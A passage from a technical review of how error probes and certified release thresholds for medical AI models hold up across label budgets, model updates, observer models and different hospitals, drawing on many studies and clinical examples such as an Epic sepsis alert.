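| | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, threshold only | 29.5% | 48.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, retrained | 0% | 5.1% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B, threshold only | 3.6% | 5.7% | 30.5% |
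| InternVL3.5-14B, retrained | 11.3% | 43.0% | 70.0% |

For Qwen, the probe trained on photographs was already good enough on scans. Using half of 500 labels for retraining left 250 for setting the threshold. The new probe was trained on only 200 questions, because the team held back a fifth of the retraining labels to decide when to stop training. For InternVL, the old probe was weak enough that retraining helped even with 250 labels.

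Across the ten combinations of model and probe on SLAKE, setting the threshold alone released more than retraining did in four combinations at 250 labels and in two at 1,000. Retraining released more in one combination at 250 labels and in six at 1,000. Nearly all the results favoring the threshold alone came from Qwen and Gemma-3-27B, the two models with the largest certified shares before retraining. With the InternalInspector probe, Gemma still released more without retraining at 1,000 labels (49.6% against 35.8%).

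An uneven split can help when labels are scarce. With 500 SLAKE labels and one threshold for all models, retraining BICR on a quarter of the labels released 14.5% of answers and succeeded in four of five samples, compared with 9.8% and two of five for the even split. Probe design also mattered. When the team replaced InternalInspector's own network with a simpler one that used the same internal states, the share of answers released at 1,000 labels rose from 18.4% to 35.3%.

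It therefore makes sense to certify the existing probe first, and to retrain it only if it releases too little and the hospital has around 1,000 labels. The hospital can try both on the same labels, but this gives it two chances of a false certificate. Allowing each attempt a 2.5% chance limits the overall chance to 5%.

Neither option worked for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which got 52.5% of SLAKE wrong and never passed there at any budget. To meet a 20% error limit, a threshold has to cut the model's odds of error more than fourfold, compared with about 1.5-fold for InternVL. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking for this kind of problem before working on the confidence score. If a model is right in a fraction $p$ of cases and the site releases a share $c$, the accuracy of the released answers can't exceed $p/c$, however good the ranking. They tested eight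 small open models on rare-disease diagnosis, and none put the right ultra-rare disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. If a site released 10% of those diagnoses, at least 54% of the released ones would be wrong, even with a perfect probe.

The check requires only an estimate of the model's accuracy, so it needs far fewer labels than a certificate. Choosing between confidence signals requires labels. Jiang and colleagues compared the score of the top diagnosis with its lead over the runner-up, and proved that unlabelled scores alone aren't enough to determine which signal would release more accurate answers.

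### What the statistical bound adds

A simpler method is to pick the most lenient threshold whose observed error on the labelled sample is 20% or less. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested this method across all budgets, samples and models. On the test questions, the error among released outputs exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds, where the excess was 0.3 points. With a 10% limit, the error exceeded the limit in 350 of 514 cases with the simpler method and 0 of 34 with certified thresholds. The cases are not independent because the samples overlap and share test questions, but this doesn't explain such a large difference.

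Failure in about half of the cases is roughly to be expected, because the search for the most lenient threshold ends close to the limit, where the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. More labels make the misses smaller but don't remove them. When the team used every available label, thresholds chosen by observed error still missed the limit in 14 of 36 cases, by at most 7.7 points.

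A threshold set with the bound releases fewer answers. For InternVL on SLAKE with BICR, the threshold chosen by observed error released 54.7% of answers, and 21.8% of those were wrong. The certified threshold released 32.2%, so a hospital using it would have to review roughly another fifth of the model's answers.

### Stricter limits

At a 10% limit, no shared threshold passed in any of the 77 main comparisons. A few single models passed, mostly on SLAKE. InternVL released 26.9% of answers on average after retraining, although not every sample produced a certificate, and Qwen released 21.6% with the threshold alone. At a 5% limit, nothing passed in any of the 462 comparisons, either for single models or for all five together.

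Part of the difficulty is the number of labels required. The team tested 100 candidate thresholds and corrected for all of them. Under their bound for a single model, even a threshold with no errors in the sample needs 39 released answers to pass at a 20% error limit, 82 at 10% and 168 at 5%. If 2.5% of the released answers were wrong, passing at 5% would take about 850. Fixed-sequence testing would lower the error-free minimums to 14, 29 and 59, so a hospital using it might need somewhat fewer labels.

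However, nothing passed at 5% on GMAI-MMBench, even though the pool contained more than 10,000 labelled questions. The models' most confident answers included too many mistakes for any of the signals to separate out.

This result is discouraging for clinical use. A 20% limit allows one in five unreviewed answers to be wrong. The actual error was lower, at most 15% for the shared certified thresholds, but few hospitals would accept even that for findings on a scan. With a 5% limit, each of these models would have to send every answer to review, so the probe would save no work. A more accurate model's error rate before review would be much closer to 5%, so these results don't rule out stricter certificates for such models.

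The released share can also overstate the work saved, because the answers safe to release tend to be less important. The team sorted question types into three levels of potential harm, which a language model had drafted and no clinician had checked. On SLAKE, the models got 79% of the lowest-harm questions right and 43% of the highest-harm ones. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the set but only 5.3% of the answers that BICR would release at a 20% limit with the best possible threshold. On GMAI-MMBench, however, the models did best on the high-harm questions, so a hospital would have to check its own case mix.

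### Counting answers, questions or images

A certificate can be invalid if related answers are counted as independent cases. All five models answered each SLAKE question, and several models tend to get the same hard question wrong. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted every answer as a separate case, BICR appeared to certify the release of 26.9% of answers, but that result was not valid. When they counted each question as one case, the figure was 6.0%. On the test questions, the error averaged over questions was 20.9% with the first threshold and 9.1% with the second, stricter one.

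A hospital with one model avoids this mistake but can make a similar one by treating questions about the same scan as independent. SLAKE's 2,094 questions concern only 180 images, so 1,000 labels contain far less independent information than 1,000 labels on separate images would. A certificate based on the number of questions covers new questions about the same images, but a hospital needs one that covers new patients.

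When the image was the unit of analysis, BICR and InternalInspector no longer passed on SLAKE without retraining. Retrained BICR still released 30.6% of answers, down from 37.6%, and retrained InternalInspector released 7.8%. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the team divided the data by question. Every test image therefore also appears in the pool of local labels, and most of those images were probably used to retrain the probes. A hospital should divide its labels by patient, so that all the questions about one person are on the same side of the split.

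### What retraining teaches the probe

A retrained probe could improve simply by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. To test this, the team trained a classifier on the question's wording and benchmark category, without the image, the answer or any hidden state.

| SLAKE, 1,000 labels | AUROC | Released at a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| BICR before retraining | 0.695 | 6.8% |
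| Question text only | 0.786 | 13.3% |
| Question text and BICR before retraining | 0.813 | 29.2% |
| BICR after retraining | 0.835 | 37.6% |

The text classifier ranked errors better than BICR did before retraining. Adding the old BICR score to the classifier achieved most of the AUROC gain from retraining BICR, but less of the gain in the share of answers released, especially on PATH-VQA, where the combination released 1.0% and retrained BICR released 11.4%. With InternalInspector, the text classifier plus the old score released more SLAKE answers than the retrained probe (24.1% against 18.4%), so retraining that probe added little.

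Learning which question types are difficult helps when a system handles many kinds of question, but not when a hospital asks the same question about every patient, such as whether a report shows narrowing at L5-S1. A text classifier would give all of those patients the same score. A vendor that reports a large gain from retraining should therefore show how well the probe ranks errors within a single question type.

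Another experiment tested whether a probe becomes less confident when the model ignores the scan. The models generally use the scan. When the team replaced it with a black image, they got wrong 61% of the questions they had answered correctly with the scan. But some answers to GMAI-MMBench questions stayed exactly the same when the team swapped the scan for each of three unrelated photographs. These answers were 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the others, so a well-calibrated score should have been slightly lower for them.

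Only P(True) fell significantly, by 1.4 points. No probe fell significantly, before or after retraining, including BICR, which was trained specifically to tell a real image from a blank one. Confidence rose by about 2 points on two of the probes. These differences are small and come from one question set and four models, but they give no reason to expect a probe to detect an answer that the model produced without using the scan.

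### Label costs in other studies

Much smaller sets of labels have done little to improve ranking. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* studied probes that read Gemma 3 4B's hidden state before it answers. The team trained each probe on eight medical question sets and tested it on a ninth. Adding 50 labelled questions from the ninth set raised mean AUROC from 0.619 to 0.641, while adding ten or fewer lowered it. On two of these sets only 6% of answers are wrong, so 50 labelled questions would include only about three errors to learn from.

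Simplifying the probe helped more and needed no local labels. Keeping only 250 of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers raised mean AUROC from 0.627 to as much as 0.689, and even choosing the 250 at random gave 0.678 on average. The full probe had apparently been fitting peculiarities of its training sets. Another method adjusted the training data to match the spread of 97 to 99 unlabelled questions from the new set. With one way of choosing the 250 numbers, this raised the mean from 0.657 to 0.691, but results for single sets ranged from a gain of 0.28 to a loss of 0.08, and a hospital would need labels to tell whether the adjustment had helped.

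A site's own labels can also fail to help when the model's score no longer separates errors from correct answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on much harder biomedical questions, the AUROC of a model's confidence fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance and too low for recalibration to help.

*CARE*, the system for checking medical summaries, needs far fewer labelled cases. On average, it leaves at most 15% of a document's important omissions unflagged. With 15 labelled documents, it could not certify any setting and had to show reviewers the entire source text, but with 25 it found a certified setting in every trial. More labels reduced the review needed. For hospital notes averaging 115 sentences, reviewers would have to look at about 99 sentences with 25 labelled documents, 79 with 100 and 71 with 350.

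This is a different kind of limit, and certifying it takes fewer labelled documents because every one counts towards it. *CARE* also uses fixed-sequence testing, which needs only 19 documents without a miss. But each document takes a lot of labelling, since 50 of those hospital notes contain nearly 5,800 sentences.

| | Labelled cases | Who judged them | What the labels achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
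| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, one threshold for five models | 1,000 to 2,500 questions | GPT-5-mini | 9% to 38% released at a 20% limit, with retrained BICR |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, Qwen alone on SLAKE | 500 questions | GPT-5-mini | 49% released at a 20% limit, without retraining |
| *CARE* | 25 to 100 documents | GPT-5 | A 15% limit on unflagged omissions |
| *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* | 50 questions | Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC up by 0.02, no certificate |
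| Xiao and colleagues | 200 discharge summaries | Two medical experts | Training and testing a detector, no certificate |

Only the last row relies on experts for all its labels. GPT-5-mini's grades matched a non-expert human's on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers, and it mostly erred by rejecting acceptable answers, which makes the certificates slightly conservative. It had the benchmark's reference answer each time, but a clinician would have to supply one for a new scan. At two minutes per case, 1,000 labels would take about 33 hours.

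A cheaper substitute is to label an answer as correct when a stronger model agrees with it. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) certifies a 5% limit in a similar way, by measuring disagreement with a full-precision reference model. That limit does not cover mistakes the two models share.

Clinicians' labels also pose a problem because clinicians disagree. When two clinicians reviewed the same 15 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, *CARE*'s thresholds left 6.7% of important omissions unflagged according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. Whether the system met the 15% limit therefore depended on whose labels were used.

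## Experiments that change the base model

A hospital that has set a threshold with its own labels may have to start again when a vendor updates or replaces the base model. It could apply the old probe's weights to the new model's hidden states, keep the old model running to process and evaluate the new model's text, or train a new probe by the same method. Evidence that one option works doesn't show that the others do. Most of the experiments used general questions or probes that detect harmful requests. The medical results come from MedQA and HealthBench, a set of medical prompts that call for long answers.

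### Why the weights don't fit another model

A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5 14B has 5,120, so a probe trained on one can't be run on the other. Matching sizes don't help much, because separately trained models arrange their information differently, and the 200th number in one has no particular relation to the 200th in the other. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports an example from outside medicine. In each of three models, a probe detected empathy almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.996), but correlations between the models' probes were close to zero (−0.06 to 0.18).

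One way round this is to translate between the two spaces. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) runs the same neutral text through both models and fits a linear map between their hidden states. If A is the old model and B the new one, the map is

$$\mathbf{h}_A\approx M\mathbf{h}_B+\mathbf{c}$$

Putting this into the old probe's raw score gives

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_A+b\;\approx\;(M^{\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}\mathbf{h}_B+(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}+b)$$

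The weights for model B are $M^{\top}\mathbf{w}$, and the constant changes too. None of this needs labels, but any error in the map carries over into the scores, and even a small constant error shifts every score relative to the threshold.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier largely kept its accuracy when moved between independently trained models in this way, although the map was fitted on data from the classifier's own task. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) fitted the map on unlabelled neutral text instead, and found that probes did not transfer better when the two models were better aligned. A hospital therefore needs labelled outputs from the new model to judge a translated probe, and can't rely on how well the map fits.

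### Fine-tuned and updated versions of one model

An update usually starts from the old model's weights, so the numbers in the hidden state mostly keep their meaning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. Each of four base models had two successors, a chat version and a version trained on reasoning text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

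A turn this large can do little damage because a probe loses separation slowly as the angle grows. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, a turn of angle $\theta$ leaves $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them, which is 87% at 30°. That would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the distilled models kept slightly more, 88% to 98% of the available separation.

The threshold was less robust. At the default cutoff of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. In a clinic, a change like this would fill the review queue with correct outputs while the AUROC still looked acceptable.

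*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that screen for unsafe content. Where an update had pushed the false-positive rate off its target, training a new probe changed AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, so the old probe still ranked content about as well as a new one and only the threshold needed resetting. The paper also describes a simple check, which is to run the harmless prompts used to set the threshold through the updated model and compare the share that score above the threshold before and after the update. This check flagged 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had moved off target and cleared 89% of the cases where it had not.

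The check would be harder to run for an error probe. A harmless prompt stays harmless after an update, but the updated model may answer an old question differently, so someone would have to label any changed answer.

Some updates do damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning degraded frozen probes and that retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. Probes for private information degraded most when the fine-tuning was about privacy. If error probes behave the same way, medical fine-tuning would damage them more than most other fine-tuning, because it is meant to change which medical questions the model gets wrong.

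In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), updating Qwen2.5 7B with only 256 examples lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. The paper proposes describing each hidden state by its distances from the hidden states of a fixed set of reference texts, because these distances depend less on how a model arranges its numbers. The more robust version of these probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

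The same training can also affect two models differently. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on invented documents about a fictional AI assistant, then applied truth probes trained before the fine-tuning. The AUROC for separating real people, places and objects from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3 14B, but only to 0.82 on Llama 3.3 70B. Probe failure may not explain all of the fall on Qwen, since the fine-tuning also made the model more inclined to treat fictional things as real.

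### System prompts and numerical precision

A hospital or vendor can change the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) without changing the model. On the original Qwen3 14B, the AUROC of Nutter and colleagues' probe on simple factual statements fell only slightly, from 1.00 without chat formatting to 0.97 with a system prompt about the fictional assistant. It fell much further in fine-tuned versions run with the training effect amplified by half, from 0.99 without chat formatting to 0.87 with a generic system prompt and 0.80 with the one about the assistant. A vendor that tests a probe on text without chat formatting could miss a failure that appears only with the hospital's own prompt.

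*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tests a hidden-state classifier on a system that answers from retrieved documents. The classifier's performance was fairly stable when the instructions were reworded, but dropped more after a larger edit that put the question before the documents.

Some software inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the prompt changes every day. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing the date alone altered performance across nine models and six datasets. A hospital that measured its base error rate in March might therefore have a different one in June with the same software. The paper recommends removing the date, or using a fixed date and reporting it.

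Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine, seems to disturb hidden states less than fine-tuning does. In *DECK* (2026), the last-layer hidden states of Llama 3 8B at 4 and 16 bits had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and probes trained separately at each precision gave the same result. But when Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, accidentally trained a probe at one precision and ran it at another, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. This is compatible with a cosine similarity of 0.98, because two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by a fifth of their length, and the hidden states for right and wrong answers may differ by less than that.

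*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.998 for probes trained on 4-bit models. That figure comes from HaluEval, where word overlap alone scores 0.98, so it is weak evidence that quantisation is harmless.

Quantisation can also make the model wrong more often, which creates the same problem as at site B. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often coding models invented software packages. For a very small model, the rate rose from 40.6% to 43.0% at 8 bits on one dataset, and from 53.6% to 98.8% at 4 bits on another. Larger models are less affected, but a hospital that quantises its model should measure the error rate again.

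### Letting one model judge another's text

All these difficulties come from changing the model that the probe reads. Using a separate model, called an observer, avoids them. The observer takes the question, any source documents and the finished answer as input, and processes them once without writing anything. The probe reads the observer's hidden states, so the probe's weights still match when the hospital changes the generator (the model that writes the answers). Only the text given to the observer changes. The generator can even be a closed model.

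Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on five models from four families, using each model's own text, and then had each detector judge text from the other four models. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure. Detectors built on larger models did better, while text generated by larger models was harder to judge, possibly because it contained correct facts that a smaller model hadn't learned. The detectors also included small trainable additions to the weights of the model they were built on. Larger models had more of these additions, which may explain part of their advantage.

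That comparison used general prompts. The team also tested probes on medical prompts from HealthBench, but each probe used the hidden states of the model that had written the text. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.856 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.873 with Llama 3.3 70B, about the same as on general prompts. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported names, dates and other entities, they caught 58% and 65% of the unsupported ones, respectively.

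In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) add a few trained vectors to the observer's input, which makes its hidden states easier for the probe to read. On trivia questions, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But for any given generator, the best detector was usually the one on the largest model, Qwen3 32B. The observer's size therefore seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answer.

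A smaller model may sometimes be enough to detect hallucinations in a larger model's text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to find where hallucinated passages began in text by Mistral 7B. The smaller model reached an AUPRC of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for Mistral's own hidden states. The evidence is thin because the test set had only 57 hallucinated passages to locate, and Mistral's own states did better with two of the five classifiers.

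### What happens to an observer's threshold

Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on four observer models, using 15,090 RAGTruth responses that people had checked against the source passages. On 2,700 test responses from six generators, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had found every method close to chance on RAGTruth, but with a much smaller test set. In a separate comparison on the training data, averaging over all tokens beat using the best single token by at least 0.10.

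The pooled AUROC is somewhat inflated because the six generators have different error rates. For the largest observer, AUROC averaged 0.857 within single generators and was 0.894 when all six were pooled. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered AUROC by no more than about 0.02, so the ranking transferred well to generators absent from training.

A fixed cutoff of 0.5 did not transfer as well. For the largest observer, F1 was 0.763 overall but only 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. About 10% of responses from those two models contained unsupported content, compared with 34.9% of responses overall.

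A low F1 doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. Suppose the cutoff catches 80% of the unsupported responses and wrongly flags 16% of the others, whichever model wrote them:

| | 34.9% unsupported | 10% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Flags that are right | 73% | 36% |
| Error among released outputs | 11.3% | 2.6% |

In this example, the lower error rate accounts for most of the fall in F1. The rest probably comes from poorer ranking or shifted scores on text by those two models. A clinic would mainly waste time on unnecessary reviews, since the error rate among released outputs is lower with the more accurate generator. Switching is dangerous when a hospital sets its threshold on an accurate model's text and then moves to a less accurate model.

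Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that a deployment with a different error rate needs its own threshold. They make no claim about medicine. Summarization, the task most like clinical documentation, was the hardest for every observer, with AUROCs from 0.770 to 0.838.

### Retraining the same kind of probe

Training a new probe on the new model avoids any mismatch, but the results for one model are a poor guide to the next. Mrykhin and Malykh used the same method on three sizes of Qwen3. These are the AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe, with the version that adds trained input vectors in brackets:

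| | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical) | 0.51 (0.52) | 0.70 (0.73) | 0.74 (0.84) |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.77 (0.79) | 0.76 (0.86) | 0.76 (0.87) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.82 (0.88) | 0.78 (0.84) | 0.70 (0.78) |

On medical questions, the probe was useless on the smallest model and improved as the models got larger, but on maths it got worse as they grew. So a vendor can't assume that a stronger base model will make its errors easier to detect, or use a trend on general questions to predict the medical result.

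The best layer also differed between models. Its median position across the three datasets was layer 19 of 28 in the smallest model, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 57 of 64 in the largest. A layer chosen on one dataset may also not work on another. In *DECK*, probes on four layers of Llama 3 8B all scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on trivia. On another question set, two of them still worked weakly and the other two failed.

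A hospital that changes its base model may also need a different signal. On trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues found that token entropy beat a linear probe with Llama 3.1 8B (0.94 against 0.92), but the probe beat token entropy with Llama 3.3 70B (0.95 against 0.84). The certified released shares in the previous section also varied widely between models. Retraining therefore requires a new validation study, in which the old layer, signal and threshold are only starting points.

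### Answers that used to be right

A probe can also become less useful when the facts change but the model stays the same. If a guideline lowers a recommended dose, a model trained earlier may still give the old dose with full confidence. That answer was correct during training, so the hidden states behind it may not resemble those behind an ordinary mistake.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used 3,511 questions about who holds a post or owns a company, and dated records to identify which facts had changed since each of six models' training cutoffs. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency detected the changed facts with an average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56. A probe trained to recognise them reached 0.80 to 0.93.

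In a simulation, the team checked 20% of the answers against current records. They found 63% of the outdated answers when they used the specialised probe to choose which answers to check, and 29% when they used a correctness probe trained in the same way. Random choice would find about 20%. Token entropy found 45%, but it has a similar weakness. Among answers that named someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff, 31% had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

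None of these questions was medical, and Elbadry and colleagues list medical guidelines as future work. A medical version might be harder because treatments change less regularly than the people who hold posts. A simpler score from their study, based only on how often each fact had changed in the past, may be more useful to a hospital. It identified 49% of the outdated answers without reading any hidden states. A clinic could send every answer about a recently revised guideline to review, regardless of its error score.

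### Choosing between a built-in probe and an observer

A probe inside the generating model takes almost no compute to run, and it can stop a doubtful answer while the model is still generating it. But the hospital needs access to the hidden states, and any change to the weights, precision or system prompt could invalidate the threshold. Such a probe suits a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and controls when the model changes.

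Using an observer means running a second model. At 16 bits, the observers in *Grounding Probes* need roughly 6 to 28 gigabytes of memory for their weights, and they took 60 to 198 milliseconds to read a response on a data-centre graphics processor. These requirements are modest compared with those of a clinician's review. The hospital can keep the observer frozen through any number of updates to the generator, and can fine-tune it to detect errors without affecting what the generator writes. Replacing the observer requires training a new probe.

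The observer's main weakness is that it has to detect the error from the text. It can compare a summary with the patient's record, but to check general medical advice it relies on its training data, which has gaps and becomes outdated. An old observer could fail to flag a withdrawn treatment, or flag a newer generator for recommending the correct replacement.

If the vendor updates the generator often, an observer is the better choice for summaries and other text with a source document, though it still has to be tested on clinical records. With either design, the hospital should not use the old threshold after an update until it has labelled a random sample of the new model's outputs, including released ones, even if the rules on software changes don't require this.

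## Retrospective hospital data: thresholds carried between hospitals

No published study appears to have fixed an error probe and its threshold at one hospital and then tested both at another, whether on intensive-care records, chest X-ray reports or summaries of notes. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* moves error probes between sets of medical questions, and it reports how well the probes rank errors, not how a fixed threshold performs. Xiao and colleagues took all their discharge summaries from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) moved a probe from the MIMIC-IV patient records to MIMIC-III, but that probe predicts diagnoses, not errors, and it needed an adapter trained on labelled MIMIC-III records. Both collections come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the documentation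 style and coding system changed but the hospital didn't.

Error probes may transfer poorly if they rely on cues that differ between hospitals. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect a pneumothorax from the hidden states of vision-language models. In the public X-ray collection ChestX-ray14, many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain, the tube that treats it. Excluding the positive cases with a drain from the test lowered the AUROC for the medical model Lingshu from 0.786 to 0.598. The drain-free group had only 92 images, and the AUROC was 0.851 on a second image set, so the hidden states seem to contain information about the condition itself. But an error probe could pick up the same kind of cue, for example if the base model is usually right when a drain is visible. The probe's scores would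 then shift at a hospital that takes most of its X-rays before treatment.

Until someone runs the direct test, the evidence has to come from other scores used to choose cases for human review, most of which are risk estimates from much simpler models. These scores are informative about thresholds because the arithmetic in the theory section applies to any score. They can't show how much a probe's scores would change at another hospital, since that depends on how the base model's hidden states respond to that hospital's wording, templates and patients.

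### A sepsis alert already in use

The best-known failure of this kind involved a sepsis prediction model rather than a language model. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, provided hospitals with the model, which scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, using an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

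The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, and about one alert in eight was right. It missed 67% of the hospitalisations with sepsis and flagged 17% of those without, so the odds of sepsis were only about 1.2 times lower among patients with no alert than among all patients. By comparison, Site A's threshold cut the odds of error fourfold. A new threshold would not have fixed the sepsis model, because it also ranked patients poorly. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, although the two groups defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap.

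Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals in the weeks around the first cancellations of elective surgery during the pandemic. The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%, so alerts per patient roughly doubled even though the model and threshold stayed the same. As with the deferral rate in the theory section, a hospital couldn't tell from the count alone whether its patients were sicker or the scores had drifted.

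In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found that the original model's performance varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network, so a hospital could not rely on a validation done at another hospital in its network.

### X-ray thresholds from one hospital at two others

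The study closest to the missing test used image classifiers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US. It set a diagnostic threshold for each finding there, then applied the same thresholds to X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

The classifiers still ranked cases well at the new hospitals. For one of them, DenseNet-121, mean AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings available in Hanoi. The thresholds transferred much less well. At Stanford, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that DenseNet-121 detected fell from 42% to under 1%, and the share of enlarged hearts fell from 41% to 14%, though the AUROC for both findings stayed above 0.82. In other cases, detection rose. The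 second classifier detected 50% of cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) at the NIH and 70% at Stanford. Adjusting every threshold by the same amount would therefore have made some of them worse.

The team also built detectors to identify which of the classifier's positive findings were wrong, which is much closer to what an error probe does. One signal was the classifier's margin, the distance between its score and the diagnostic threshold. Another was how strongly the saliency map, a heat map of the image areas that influenced the decision, was concentrated on the chest.

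| DenseNet-121, positive findings | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any review | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUROC of the margin for detecting errors | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of the saliency measure | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The margin was a weak but fairly steady signal. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of findings with the largest margins lowered the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%. The saliency measure was useless at the NIH and Stanford but somewhat informative in Hanoi.

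Adding saliency-map concentration to the other confidence signals in a detector fitted at the NIH lowered its AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023. At the NIH, after adjustment for the other signals, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned a small negative weight for concentration. In Hanoi, such findings were less likely to be wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on Hanoi's labels, the weight became positive, but concentration still did not clearly improve the detector.

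An error probe on hidden states has thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from the first hospital's data which of them would have the wrong sign at the next. This is an argument for small probes, like the ones restricted to 250 numbers that transferred better between question sets. The X-ray study carried fixed thresholds between hospitals for the diagnoses but not for the error detectors, which it judged only by how well they ranked the findings. Part of the apparent shift may also be a change in labelling, since the NIH's labels come from automatic reading of reports and the others from panels of radiologists.

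### When coverage collapses

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) reports that conformal thresholds lost most of their coverage under an extreme shift between hospitals. Eniolade trained five classifiers for chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5% of the 400 patients had the disease. The thresholds were set for 90% coverage and then applied to 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on the Indian test patients and between 21% and 25% on the Boston patients.

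The logistic regression model shows how such a system could fail without warning. It gave each of the 97 Boston patients a single answer, and its coverage was 23.7%, exactly the share of patients with the disease, as it would be if the model had declared all of them ill. A system that releases every case with a single answer would have released all of these patients, about 76% of them with the wrong answer, and sent none to review. On the Indian test patients, it would have deferred about 7%. The gradient-boosted model failed more visibly, because neither answer met the threshold for 53% of the Boston patients, and those cases would have gone to a human.

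These numbers are a worst case and a poor guide to an ordinary move between hospitals. The Boston records are a small public sample meant for testing software. All of them lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, so close to chance that no choice of threshold could have helped.

### Separate thresholds for patients with missing measurements

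Missing inputs are also common in ordinary hospital records, and which ones are missing depends on local habits. One hospital may measure lactate in nearly every intensive-care patient and another only in those who look very ill. You, Ou and colleagues tested whether separate conformal thresholds for patients with and without a given measurement would transfer between hospitals better than one threshold for everyone.

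The team used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals in the eICU database, and 58,879 patients from six care units at Beth Israel Deaconess. Three kinds of model predicted death in hospital from the first day's data. The team used each hospital for one of four purposes: training the model, choosing the measurement, setting the thresholds or testing them. They repeated this with ten allocations of the eICU hospitals. In each allocation, they chose the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, which was urine output five times and bicarbonate five times. They made this choice at hospitals that weren't used to set the thresholds, so it couldn't bias the thresholds.

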